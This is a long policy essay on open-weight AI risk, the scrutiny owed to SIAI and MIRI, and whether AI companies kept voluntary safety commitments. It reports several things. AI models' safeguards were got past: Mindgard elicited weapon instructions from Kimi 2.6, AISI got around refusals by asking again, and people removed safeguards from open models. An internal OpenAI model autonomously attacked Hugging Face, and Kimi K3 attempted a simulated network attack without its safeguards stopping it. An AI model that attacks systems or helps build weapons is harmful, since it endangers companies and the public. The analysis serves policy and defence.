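If published models always lag behind the best closed models, they cannot introduce new abilities, but they can make existing ones available without the closed developers' safeguards. The lag determines how long defenders have to prepare.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the skills needed for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In October Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months on its own cyber index.

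The delay may not keep shrinking. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the delay grew again. AISI also warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would soon match the unusually large advances of two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April.

Kimi K3, which came out later that July, did not match the leading American models in tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model. In another test, the leading models turned an average of 20 out of 41 known browser flaws into the most serious kind of exploit, and Kimi K3 managed none.

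Kimi K3 finished the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence of what the model could do to well-protected companies.

These delays make Bostrom's example look realistic. If a leading company paused for six months to make its AI safe, open models four months behind might overtake it, as might its closed competitors. But if the developers of open models keep up partly by copying the leaders, the pause would slow them down too, and their models might not overtake it.

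The same figures lend some support to the defender in the 2010 thread, since no company has released a model far ahead of the best open-weight models. But the comparison covers only released models, and a company could have a much larger lead with a model it uses only internally.

### What people have done with released weights

Most documented criminal use of AI involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from RUSI, a British defence and security institute. This is weaker evidence for the safety of open weights than it seems, because a company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and report it, but nobody can see what people do with a model on their own machines. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and said it had banned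 the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* pointed out that this kind of oversight is harder with open weights.

The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models on computers that anyone could reach over the internet. They could read the standing instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity such as fraud, harassment or hacking. They also found hundreds of cases in which someone had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, gives no count of actual crimes, so the study shows that many people could misuse open models, but not how much damage they do.

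People can easily find AI models that will not refuse requests. CBS News counted more than 8,000 search results for such models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It also reported that a security firm, Mindgard, got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Researchers regularly get past the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can then fix the flaw for every user at once.

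AISI had little trouble with safeguards when it tested open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again. AISI reported that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. Low prices help thieves and small charities testing their own defences equally.

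The most worrying of these results came in October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software companies that publish a fix before delivering it to users can no longer assume that the delay is harmless.

Developers can test a model for dangerous capabilities before they publish it. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since 2019. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers first made versions of the model that were as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Those versions were still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This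 was a better test than checking whether the original model refused harmful requests, because it accounted for how malicious users might alter the weights. The release could still be harmful, because OpenAI cannot monitor or cut off people who run gpt-oss themselves, as it could with o3 users.

### How open weights help defenders

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from an attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the company's systems. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) notes that this also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys in it, within the company.

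At the time, Hugging Face did not know what kind of model had attacked it. Commey (2026) reports in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that OpenAI later identified the model mainly responsible as IM1, a research model that it used only internally and had been testing with reduced safeguards. Investigators had help from a model that anyone could download. The critic in 2010 worried about how many people could launch an AI, but in this case OpenAI had kept the model private and it still attacked another company.

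This is only one incident, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. Commey notes that the incident does not show that publishing IM1 would have prevented the attack. Companies that run closed models could also solve the problem by arranging in advance to give approved security teams less restricted access. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested open model ready for work that those safeguards block.

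For some defensive work, open models are now about as good as closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared them at writing the searches and rules that security teams use to detect attacks. On each of five measures, the best open and closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. The typical closed model still did better on four measures.

Outside security, open weights also reduce market concentration, as AISI observed in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging governments not to ban open weights. They argued that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied a few days later that open weights seemed at least as likely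 to make safeguards harder to develop.

Both sides have money at stake, since NVIDIA sells chips to people who run their own models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), considered Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but warned that restricting access could favour large AI companies.

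### What a release adds, and why nobody can undo it

A developer can publish private model weights later, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has already published. People can share those copies or remove their safeguards. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but this does not affect existing copies. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version.

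A developer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has a reason to wait before publishing it. But waiting also delays people who would have used the model well. Whether the possible danger outweighs that delay depends on what people could already get without the model.

Commey sets this out in a model. Suppose that a developer withholds its weights, and that members of group i obtain an equally good substitute at a rate of λ per year, whether by theft, by buying access through an intermediary or by downloading a competitor's model. The chance that a member still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer's model is worth q to that group, publishing it adds an expected

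q × e^(−λt)

to what the group can do by then.

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as states and organised criminals, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The table shows what these rates imply and adds a third group, casual attackers, who would never find a substitute.

| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds the weights | Share of the model's value that publishing adds after one year | After three years |
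|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 13 months | 39% | 6% |
| Ordinary defenders | 17 months | 50% | 12% |
| Casual attackers | Indefinite | 100% | 100% |

At these rates, withholding the model delays defenders longer than it delays the most capable attackers, which is the strongest argument for release. But casual attackers gain the most from publication, so whether it makes the world safer depends on how much harm they can do with the model and how well defenders use it.

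A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. This gives a defender a head start only if it puts its protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders complete the work at a rate of μ per year and the release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the attackers' rate. If defenders need six months on average, a six-month wait before publication gives a typical defender about a 52% chance of being ready in time. A year's wait raises this to 64%, but even if the developer never published, the chance would be only 68%, because attackers would often find a substitute first.

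Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The best policy was publishing with safeguards in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping control of the model in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. With wider ranges, keeping control was best almost as often as publishing with safeguards. Keeping control was best 38% of the time when the severity of casual misuse was in the highest quarter of its range, but under 3% of the time when it was in the lowest.

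Developers can easily misuse the argument about substitutes. Each can say, perhaps correctly, that its release adds little risk because a rival's model is nearly as good, but many small increases can add up to a large one. Kimi K3, for example, was better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, and the next developer to publish can cite Kimi K3. The comparison also has to be with models that attackers can use for the same purpose. A closed model that would refuse to help them, or whose developer would notice and ban them, is not a full substitute for one they can run in private.

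Nobody has measured how quickly attackers and defenders obtain substitutes. AISI and Epoch AI have measured how long a comparable open model takes to appear, but a group may get hold of a closed model sooner, or may need much longer to use an open one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, far more than a small hospital is likely to have.

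## What scrutiny do small safety research organisations owe?

If publishing some AI research can be dangerous, a small research group may have good reason to keep its work secret. But a group with nothing to show could give the same reason, and donors would find it hard to tell the difference. SIAI's supporters faced this problem in 2011 and again in 2018, when the organisation, by then called MIRI, decided to keep most of its new research private.

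A group can keep a result secret and still be open about other things. Outsiders can read its accounts, see what it pays its staff and ask who checks the bank statements. They can judge its competence from its published work and compare its past predictions with what happened. They can also examine its reasons for secrecy, which it can usually explain in general terms without revealing the research.

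### What the tax returns showed

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, which anyone can read. A LessWrong member with no connection to SIAI downloaded its returns for 2002 to 2009 and published an analysis, *SIAI—An Examination* (2011). The member had expected that SIAI lost money, paid Yudkowsky about $70,000 and relied on many small donations, but was wrong on all three counts.

SIAI had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008, but it did not have enough in reserve to cover a year's spending. It depended heavily on a few rich supporters, three of whom gave $323,000 between them in 2007. Yudkowsky's pay for 2009 appeared as $95,000, though he explained that the payroll company had counted an extra month.

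The volunteer also found two mistakes. A total in the 2004 return was wrong by less than $5. The 2006 return began with $70,179 less than the previous year's figures implied, probably because SIAI had left some expenses out of part of the earlier return. Later returns showed the expected balances, so no money was missing. But the 2009 return reported that someone had stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

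The volunteer nevertheless thought SIAI used its money very efficiently, and decided to donate. But Luke Muehlhauser, who began as an intern at SIAI in April 2011 and became its executive director that November, later wrote that as an intern he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. By his account, SIAI had been ignoring its accountant's recommendations and hardly tracked what its major projects cost.

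The volunteer had read the returns correctly. They record how much an organisation receives and spends, but until something goes wrong they show little about how well anyone controls the spending. The volunteer also asked how donors would ever verify the value of SIAI's core research, and suggested consulting GiveWell.

### GiveWell's questions

Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's leaders, was already sceptical of SIAI. In GiveWell's short post *Singularity Summit* (2010), he took the risks of AI seriously but did not consider SIAI a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he argued that projects with visible results in the short or medium term are more accountable, because events can show whether the beliefs behind them are right.

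When Karnofsky interviewed SIAI's staff in 2011, they told him that it spent about $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. They had no immediate plans for using more money. Karnofsky wrote in January 2012 that SIAI's representatives had since implied that it could use more, but had shown no interest in explaining how. Donors could reasonably expect that explanation, and it would not have revealed any research.

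Karnofsky also told the staff that he saw few impressive achievements, such as patents, commercially viable inventions or publications outside philosophy. Although he did not think SIAI's mission required any of these, he thought that people with rare insight should be able to produce some, and that trying would make them answerable to something besides their own intuitions.

The staff accepted that they had to prove themselves and said they were trying to publish in academic journals. They were less sure about patents and products, because knowledge that helped people build AGI in general could help someone build an unfriendly one first. Karnofsky suggested fields he considered harmless, such as speech recognition and translation. SIAI disagreed, and later events give its caution some support, because in 2017 Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the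 design behind today's language models. SIAI itself may have had nothing comparable to hide.

SIAI's staff pointed to the support of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had spent several days looking for a good rebuttal of their ideas and found none. GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which Tallinn said he would like SIAI to develop more safety tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted it was hard to assess the value of such tools so far in advance, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Tallinn's support was evidence that the arguments had convinced an intelligent person, but not that SIAI was able to do the work.

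### The 2012 critique and the reply

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) advised donors that withholding money from SIAI would probably do more for its mission than giving. He used only information that SIAI had made public.

His first objection was that a "Friendly" AI would be extremely dangerous even if SIAI had a formal argument for its safety and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because he thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. His second objection was that SIAI had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, displays a good route but does not drive the car. An advanced AI could likewise recommend actions without taking them. Finally, he thought SIAI's predictions depended on too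 many specific assumptions about how AI would develop.

Karnofsky also criticised SIAI as an organisation for its lack of impressive endorsements, its apparent belief that its own people were unusually rational, and how little of its time it spent developing theory. He thought the theft showed a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and that SIAI had not explained it properly in public.

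Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or that SIAI had not answered them clearly in writing. He said that since September 2011 SIAI had introduced a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a public list of research problems, and that three or four people now regularly checked its bank accounts. He claimed that SIAI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function", not that it was doing very well.

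Most of these changes came before Karnofsky's article, so it cannot have caused them, though his earlier questions may have helped. The article did produce detailed answers that readers could judge for themselves. Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised response, and SIAI supplied about 14,000, including Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* and an essay by Yudkowsky on tool AI. Yudkowsky argued that a tool could also be dangerous if its design was wrong, and that making one safe would require much the same expertise.

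| Form of scrutiny | What outsiders could establish | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's reading of the tax returns, 2011 | Income, spending, senior pay, dependence on large donors, the theft | Whether SIAI controlled its spending; whether its research was any good |
| GiveWell's interview, 2011 | Current projects, salaries, plans for more money, general reasons for secrecy | Whether SIAI had valuable unpublished ideas |
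| Karnofsky's critique, 2012 | Gaps in the published arguments; few outside signs of competence | Whether SIAI would succeed despite these |
| Muehlhauser's list, 2012 | What SIAI's own director thought had been wrong | Whether all the changes were working, since nobody outside had checked |

An outside audit would have helped with the last of these. One commenter on the reply had a friend studying accounting and finance who said he would never donate to an organisation without one. Muehlhauser answered that SIAI first needed a bookkeeper to put its records in order, that audits were expensive and that he thought most charities of its size went without. He offered to reserve donations for an audit if people gave money for that purpose. (Yudkowsky added that SIAI had recently passed an audit by the tax authority.)

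The theft also shows why charities might prefer to disclose less. Muehlhauser knew of a charity that had suffered a larger theft and told nobody, because donors would have punished it for the loss and given it no credit for honesty. A donor who avoids every charity that admits to a theft favours those that hide one. SIAI's board expected to be punished too. Yudkowsky said it reported the theft partly because it owed donors honesty, and partly because embezzlers often move from one charity to another until somebody reports them.

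### Is it unfair to ask a small group for proof?

SIAI's defenders had a reasonable complaint about timing. Yudkowsky argued that SIAI had survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors had supported it before it was well run. If they had all waited for better management, SIAI might have closed before it could improve.

Muehlhauser did not think a lack of money explained the earlier failures. He pointed out that many of the improvements were standard advice from a beginner's guide to running non-profits and had needed very few resources. The list of research problems, for instance, had taken him 16 hours. A small group may not be able to afford a large accounting firm, but it can have a second person check the bank account.

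Explaining strategy takes more time. On LessWrong, Muehlhauser opposed publishing the minutes of SIAI's board meetings, because SIAI would then have to explain every decision or face criticism for those that looked arbitrary. He thought he would learn more from an hour each with two well-informed researchers, Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom, than from four hours writing up his thinking for strangers to comment on. Another participant predicted that if SIAI did publish its minutes, the real discussions would take place before the meetings. Publishing a short explanation of each major decision would probably inform donors better than the minutes and leave staff free to speak frankly.

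It is harder to decide how much proof of competence to demand. SIAI was working on a problem that might take decades, so it could not show donors the finished result, and developing commercial products would have taken its few researchers away from it. But Karnofsky argued in his response to SIAI's reply that the broader an organisation's mission, the more impressive its team should be. That seems right for SIAI, which hoped eventually to build an AI that would reshape the world. Donors could ask for evidence that its staff had done something difficult well, even if they could not expect proof that it would succeed.

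Some supporters thought even this was unnecessary. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met had defended MIRI mainly by saying its goal was so important that an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. If that were enough, no finding about MIRI's competence could count against giving. SIAI's own staff had rejected the argument in the 2011 interview.

Karnofsky kept questioning MIRI after the critique. In October 2013 he met its leaders to discuss their plans, and Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him asking what each person was working on. They could answer in some detail because MIRI's technical work was not yet secret by default.

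### MIRI's private research

In November 2018 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares described MIRI's work as an attempt to become less confused about AI, so that researchers could at least state precisely what it would mean to make an advanced system safe. He could not predict where the resulting ideas would lead. He said they might resemble interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound so that users know how large the error could be. This makes calculations more dependable but no faster, and publishing a similar advance in AI would be harmless. But the ideas might instead resemble probability theory,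 which was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might help other people build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

He also said that researchers working in public held back from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, and that they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He thought writing for outsiders took time from research and did little good, because most AI researchers had no use for half-finished theories.

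These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. The risk of speeding up dangerous AI is a reason to withhold ideas, perhaps for many years. The need for free discussion is a reason for closed meetings, but the participants could still publish whatever they later judged safe. If the only problem is that writing takes time, a one-page summary of the year's progress could be written quickly. A donor could accept secrecy about a dangerous result and still ask for the summary.

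Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and work with people elsewhere. He also warned that donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. He said he was explaining how he saw the decision, not giving an argument that should persuade any rational person. Donors would have only a private assurance that the hidden work was valuable.

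Many donors accepted it. MIRI opened a fundraiser four days after the announcement, and MIRI (2018) reported raising $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but short of its second, $1.2 million. The donations show that hundreds of people trusted MIRI or valued its published work. They are not evidence about the new research, which most donors had presumably never seen.

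One donor, who reviewed AI safety organisations every year to advise others, found the policy very awkward. Paying people who say their work is important but secret encourages charlatans, while refusing to pay them encourages honest researchers to publish things they shouldn't. The donor noted that a group might also publish nothing because it had produced nothing worth publishing, or because it enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. One possible solution was for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it.

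Someone else replied that abuse was not a worry at MIRI, because its daily work seemed to be going on much as before, but agreed that the secrecy was bad for recruitment and for other researchers. People who know an organisation well can sometimes make this kind of judgement. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) advises donors to use such local knowledge, especially to support work that is hard for others to assess. But a donor without those connections can only trust somebody who has them, and friends of the researchers may be slow to notice that a project is failing.

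Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, a cryptographer, about proofs that a system is secure. Such proofs often turn out to be wrong or rest on a faulty definition of security, even after decades of work on how to write them. Wei Dai expected proofs about a Friendly AI to be even more error-prone. A small group that checks its own proofs in private should therefore be less confident in them than cryptographers are in theirs.

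### How the policy turned out

Soares had predicted that the policy would produce "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research. Outsiders could compare this prediction with the results without seeing the research. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the work its leaders had been most excited about, which they had begun in 2017. It quoted Soares as saying that this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

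The failure of MIRI's ideas does not prove that secrecy was a mistake. They might have failed just as quickly in public, and outside readers might not have understood them. No one outside MIRI can say whether it gave up on something valuable.

MIRI's admission counts in favour of its honesty. A group that wanted to keep collecting money for worthless secret research would be unlikely to announce that the research had failed. But donors learned of the failure only when MIRI chose to tell them, in a year for which it had projected a budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million. With regular progress reports, even vague ones, they might have anticipated it.

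MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the organisation's new top priority was public communication and policy change, because it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. It hoped instead for international agreements to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI continued to support some technical research, but donors could now read and judge its main work for themselves.

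A group that returns to secret research could do more to help its donors by showing the work to a few readers they trust and publishing those readers' general opinion. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each secret result, as some developers do for model weights. If it later released the result, anyone could confirm that the group had written it by the time it published the fingerprint. Donors could not use the fingerprint to judge whether the result was any good, but it would prevent the group from inventing past successes.

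How much a group owes also depends on what it is doing. Donors can ask for accounts and progress reports because they are paying, and can stop if they are dissatisfied. People who have given nothing have a weaker claim on a group of theorists with a budget of $500,000. Their claim would be much stronger if the group started building a system that could endanger the public. A lack of staff would then be a poor excuse for not explaining its safety precautions, because a group too small to explain them is probably too small to take them.

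### Groups that assess AI companies

Some non-profits and public bodies now test AI companies' models or measure their progress. They may have good reason to keep a dangerous test result private, but they seldom have good reason to withhold the names of their funders. Their independence is part of what they offer the public, so they should disclose more about their finances than a research group of the same size.

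The people who examined SIAI set a reasonable example. The volunteer said at the outset that they had no affiliation with SIAI and had not donated before, but had pledged to pay for someone to attend one of its training camps. Karnofsky said that the arguments were his own, not GiveWell's, and named nine people who had commented on his draft, including Dario Amodei.

Assessors of AI companies have closer ties to those they examine, because they often need the companies' cooperation. METR, an American non-profit that tests leading models, said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that they had given it free access to models and computing credits. This disclosure is useful because a company could withdraw free access from an assessor whose findings it disliked. Britain's AISI gets its money from the government rather than the companies, but it answers to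 ministers who also want those companies to invest in the country.

Epoch AI was slow to disclose a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's contract prevented it from revealing OpenAI's involvement until about the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test in December 2024. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI may not have misused its access, but people who heard about the score needed to know that OpenAI had paid for the test.

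An assessor can refuse any contract that would hide who is paying. It can also list its funders and anything it receives free from the companies it assesses, and say whether its staff own shares in those companies or have recently worked for them. Even a group with two employees could keep such a list up to date.

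## How well have AI developers kept their informal assurances?

Since 2023, AI companies have made enough public promises for outsiders to compare some of them with what the companies later did. But developers often worded their promises so loosely that people still disagree about whether the promises were broken.

### The commitments to the White House

In 2023, leading AI companies made a set of voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score each company's actions against a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%.

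These scores depend on what a company has disclosed as well as what it has done, so a company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it would score the same as one that leaves them unprotected. This favours large companies with staff to write policies and reports, which may partly explain why the Forum's members did so well. The scores also depend on how the researchers interpreted the commitments, which were often too vague to show what a company had to do to satisfy them.

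The study found a design flaw in the commitments, which came with no way to monitor what the companies did or report it to the public. As a result, even after two years of promises and a systematic search, much of what the companies had done remained uncertain. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse adopted some of the study's recommendations, so a voluntary scheme need not have all the faults of the 2023 one.

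Some companies now report on themselves. Anthropic has a web page, last updated in July 2026, about how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Readers can learn a good deal from such a page about what the company says it does, but the company chooses what to report, and it can be "working towards" a commitment for years without meeting it.

A company's good score on one set of promises is also a poor guide to whether it will keep others. OpenAI, the top scorer, broke a different promise it made in 2023, and this has become the best-known example of an AI company failing to keep its word.

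### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* promised that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost every experiment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team.

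OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller share of the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Leike also complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

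In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its real share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes these passages and OpenAI's denial that it was saving better hardware for work that made money. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

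Most of the sources are anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. They also disagree about when the trouble began. Five of Kahn's sources said it grew worse after Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had been short of chips from the start. But they agree on the main point, Leike supported it under his own name, and OpenAI has not published any figures that contradict it.

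OpenAI says it is keeping the promise. In July 2024 five senators asked the company, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether it would honour its commitment and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources it was using for AI safety research. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company and not just one team. He did not say how much OpenAI had used so far.

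The original announcement partly supports this, since it called the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts any safety research towards the promise, the promise has become much easier to keep.

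The 20% figure was also ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate it, and gave several possible readings. The table applies these readings to an invented case in which the machines OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
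| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

OpenAI disbanded the team in the first of the four years, when its promise required 20 units on one reading and one on another. The 1% to 2% that the New Yorker's sources described might satisfy the loosest reading, though the comparison is rough because those sources seem to have meant a share of all OpenAI's computing power, which was probably growing. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it will provide most of the promised computing power in the remaining months.

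Hardly anyone who read the announcement in 2023 would have taken it as a promise of 1%. OpenAI broke the promise as most people understood it, at least to the team it had created for the purpose, though it may have kept to the wording. The promise had the same defect as the Marshall Plan announcement that Schelling criticised.

The promise benefited OpenAI long before anyone could judge whether it had been kept. Leike told the New Yorker that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool", and the magazine estimated that the promised computing power might have been worth more than a billion dollars. A developer that makes a promise like this benefits at once, because staff stay and the public worries less, while any consequences of breaking it come later. OpenAI did face hostile articles and questions from senators, because two well-known researchers resigned in the same week and one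 of them complained publicly.

### A verbal agreement about test questions

OpenAI also gave an assurance to Epoch AI, the research group that wrote the FrontierMath problems with OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI described the assurance in January 2025, after one of its contractors complained on LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement (Fortune, 2025).

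OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions in the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. A model trained on a test's answers can repeat them without being any better at mathematics. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, said in the discussion under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not use the material in training.

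Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, and OpenAI's side has denied using the problems to train its o1 and o3 models or to guide their development. The denial covers more than the agreement. A company can promise not to train on a set of questions and still use them to choose between versions of a model, which would also inflate the final score.

Epoch AI can use the 50 questions to check, because a model that has seen the other 250 should do noticeably better on those than on the 50 it has never seen. OpenAI announced o3's score, a little over 25%, in December 2024. When the dispute broke out the following month, Epoch AI was still preparing the unseen questions, and its project lead said it could not vouch for the score until it had used them.

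The check is also less sensitive than it sounds. Suppose that an honest model has a 25% chance of solving any question, and that the two sets are equally hard. The standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067,

or about 7 percentage points. Luck alone will often produce a gap of that size, so Epoch AI would need to see one of about 13 points before it had good reason for suspicion. The unseen questions could reveal that a model had memorised many answers, but they would probably miss a small advantage.

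Epoch AI has since become more open about the arrangement. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, its results page for the hardest FrontierMath problems, states that OpenAI paid for the test and has exclusive access to part of it, so readers can now discount OpenAI's scores. But readers still have only the two organisations' word for the agreement, which was never written down, so the two could come to remember it differently.

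### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic has tried to make its main safety promise more specific. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the precautions it must take to what its models can do. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), based on reporting by Bloomberg, explains how the policy deals with biological weapons. A model at the second safety level might give instructions for making such a weapon, but not reliably, and not in more detail than an internet search would. A model at the third level could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge to make one. Before releasing a third-level model, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and block dangerous answers. If it could not do so immediately, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

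The policy soon faced a modest test. In February 2025, when Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that people might be able to use the model to make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and Amodei was finishing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

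Anthropic did what it had said it would do, at a bad moment for the business. But the delay was short, and the company did not have to keep the harder part of its promise because the tests showed that the model had not reached the third level. If it had, Anthropic would have had to hold it back until the safeguards were ready, perhaps for months. The public learned about the decision from journalists some time afterwards, and nobody outside the company would have been in a position to object if Amodei had decided the other way.

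A year later Anthropic changed the promise. The Next Web reports that over about six months in the first half of 2026, the company weakened its safety pledge, withheld its most powerful model from the public, called for the whole industry to slow down, and then released the model anyway. Critics who see hypocrisy in this may be partly right. But a company that releases a model a few months after withholding it may have made it safe in the meantime, or may have given in to competition. Outsiders can tell which only if the company said beforehand what would have to change before release.

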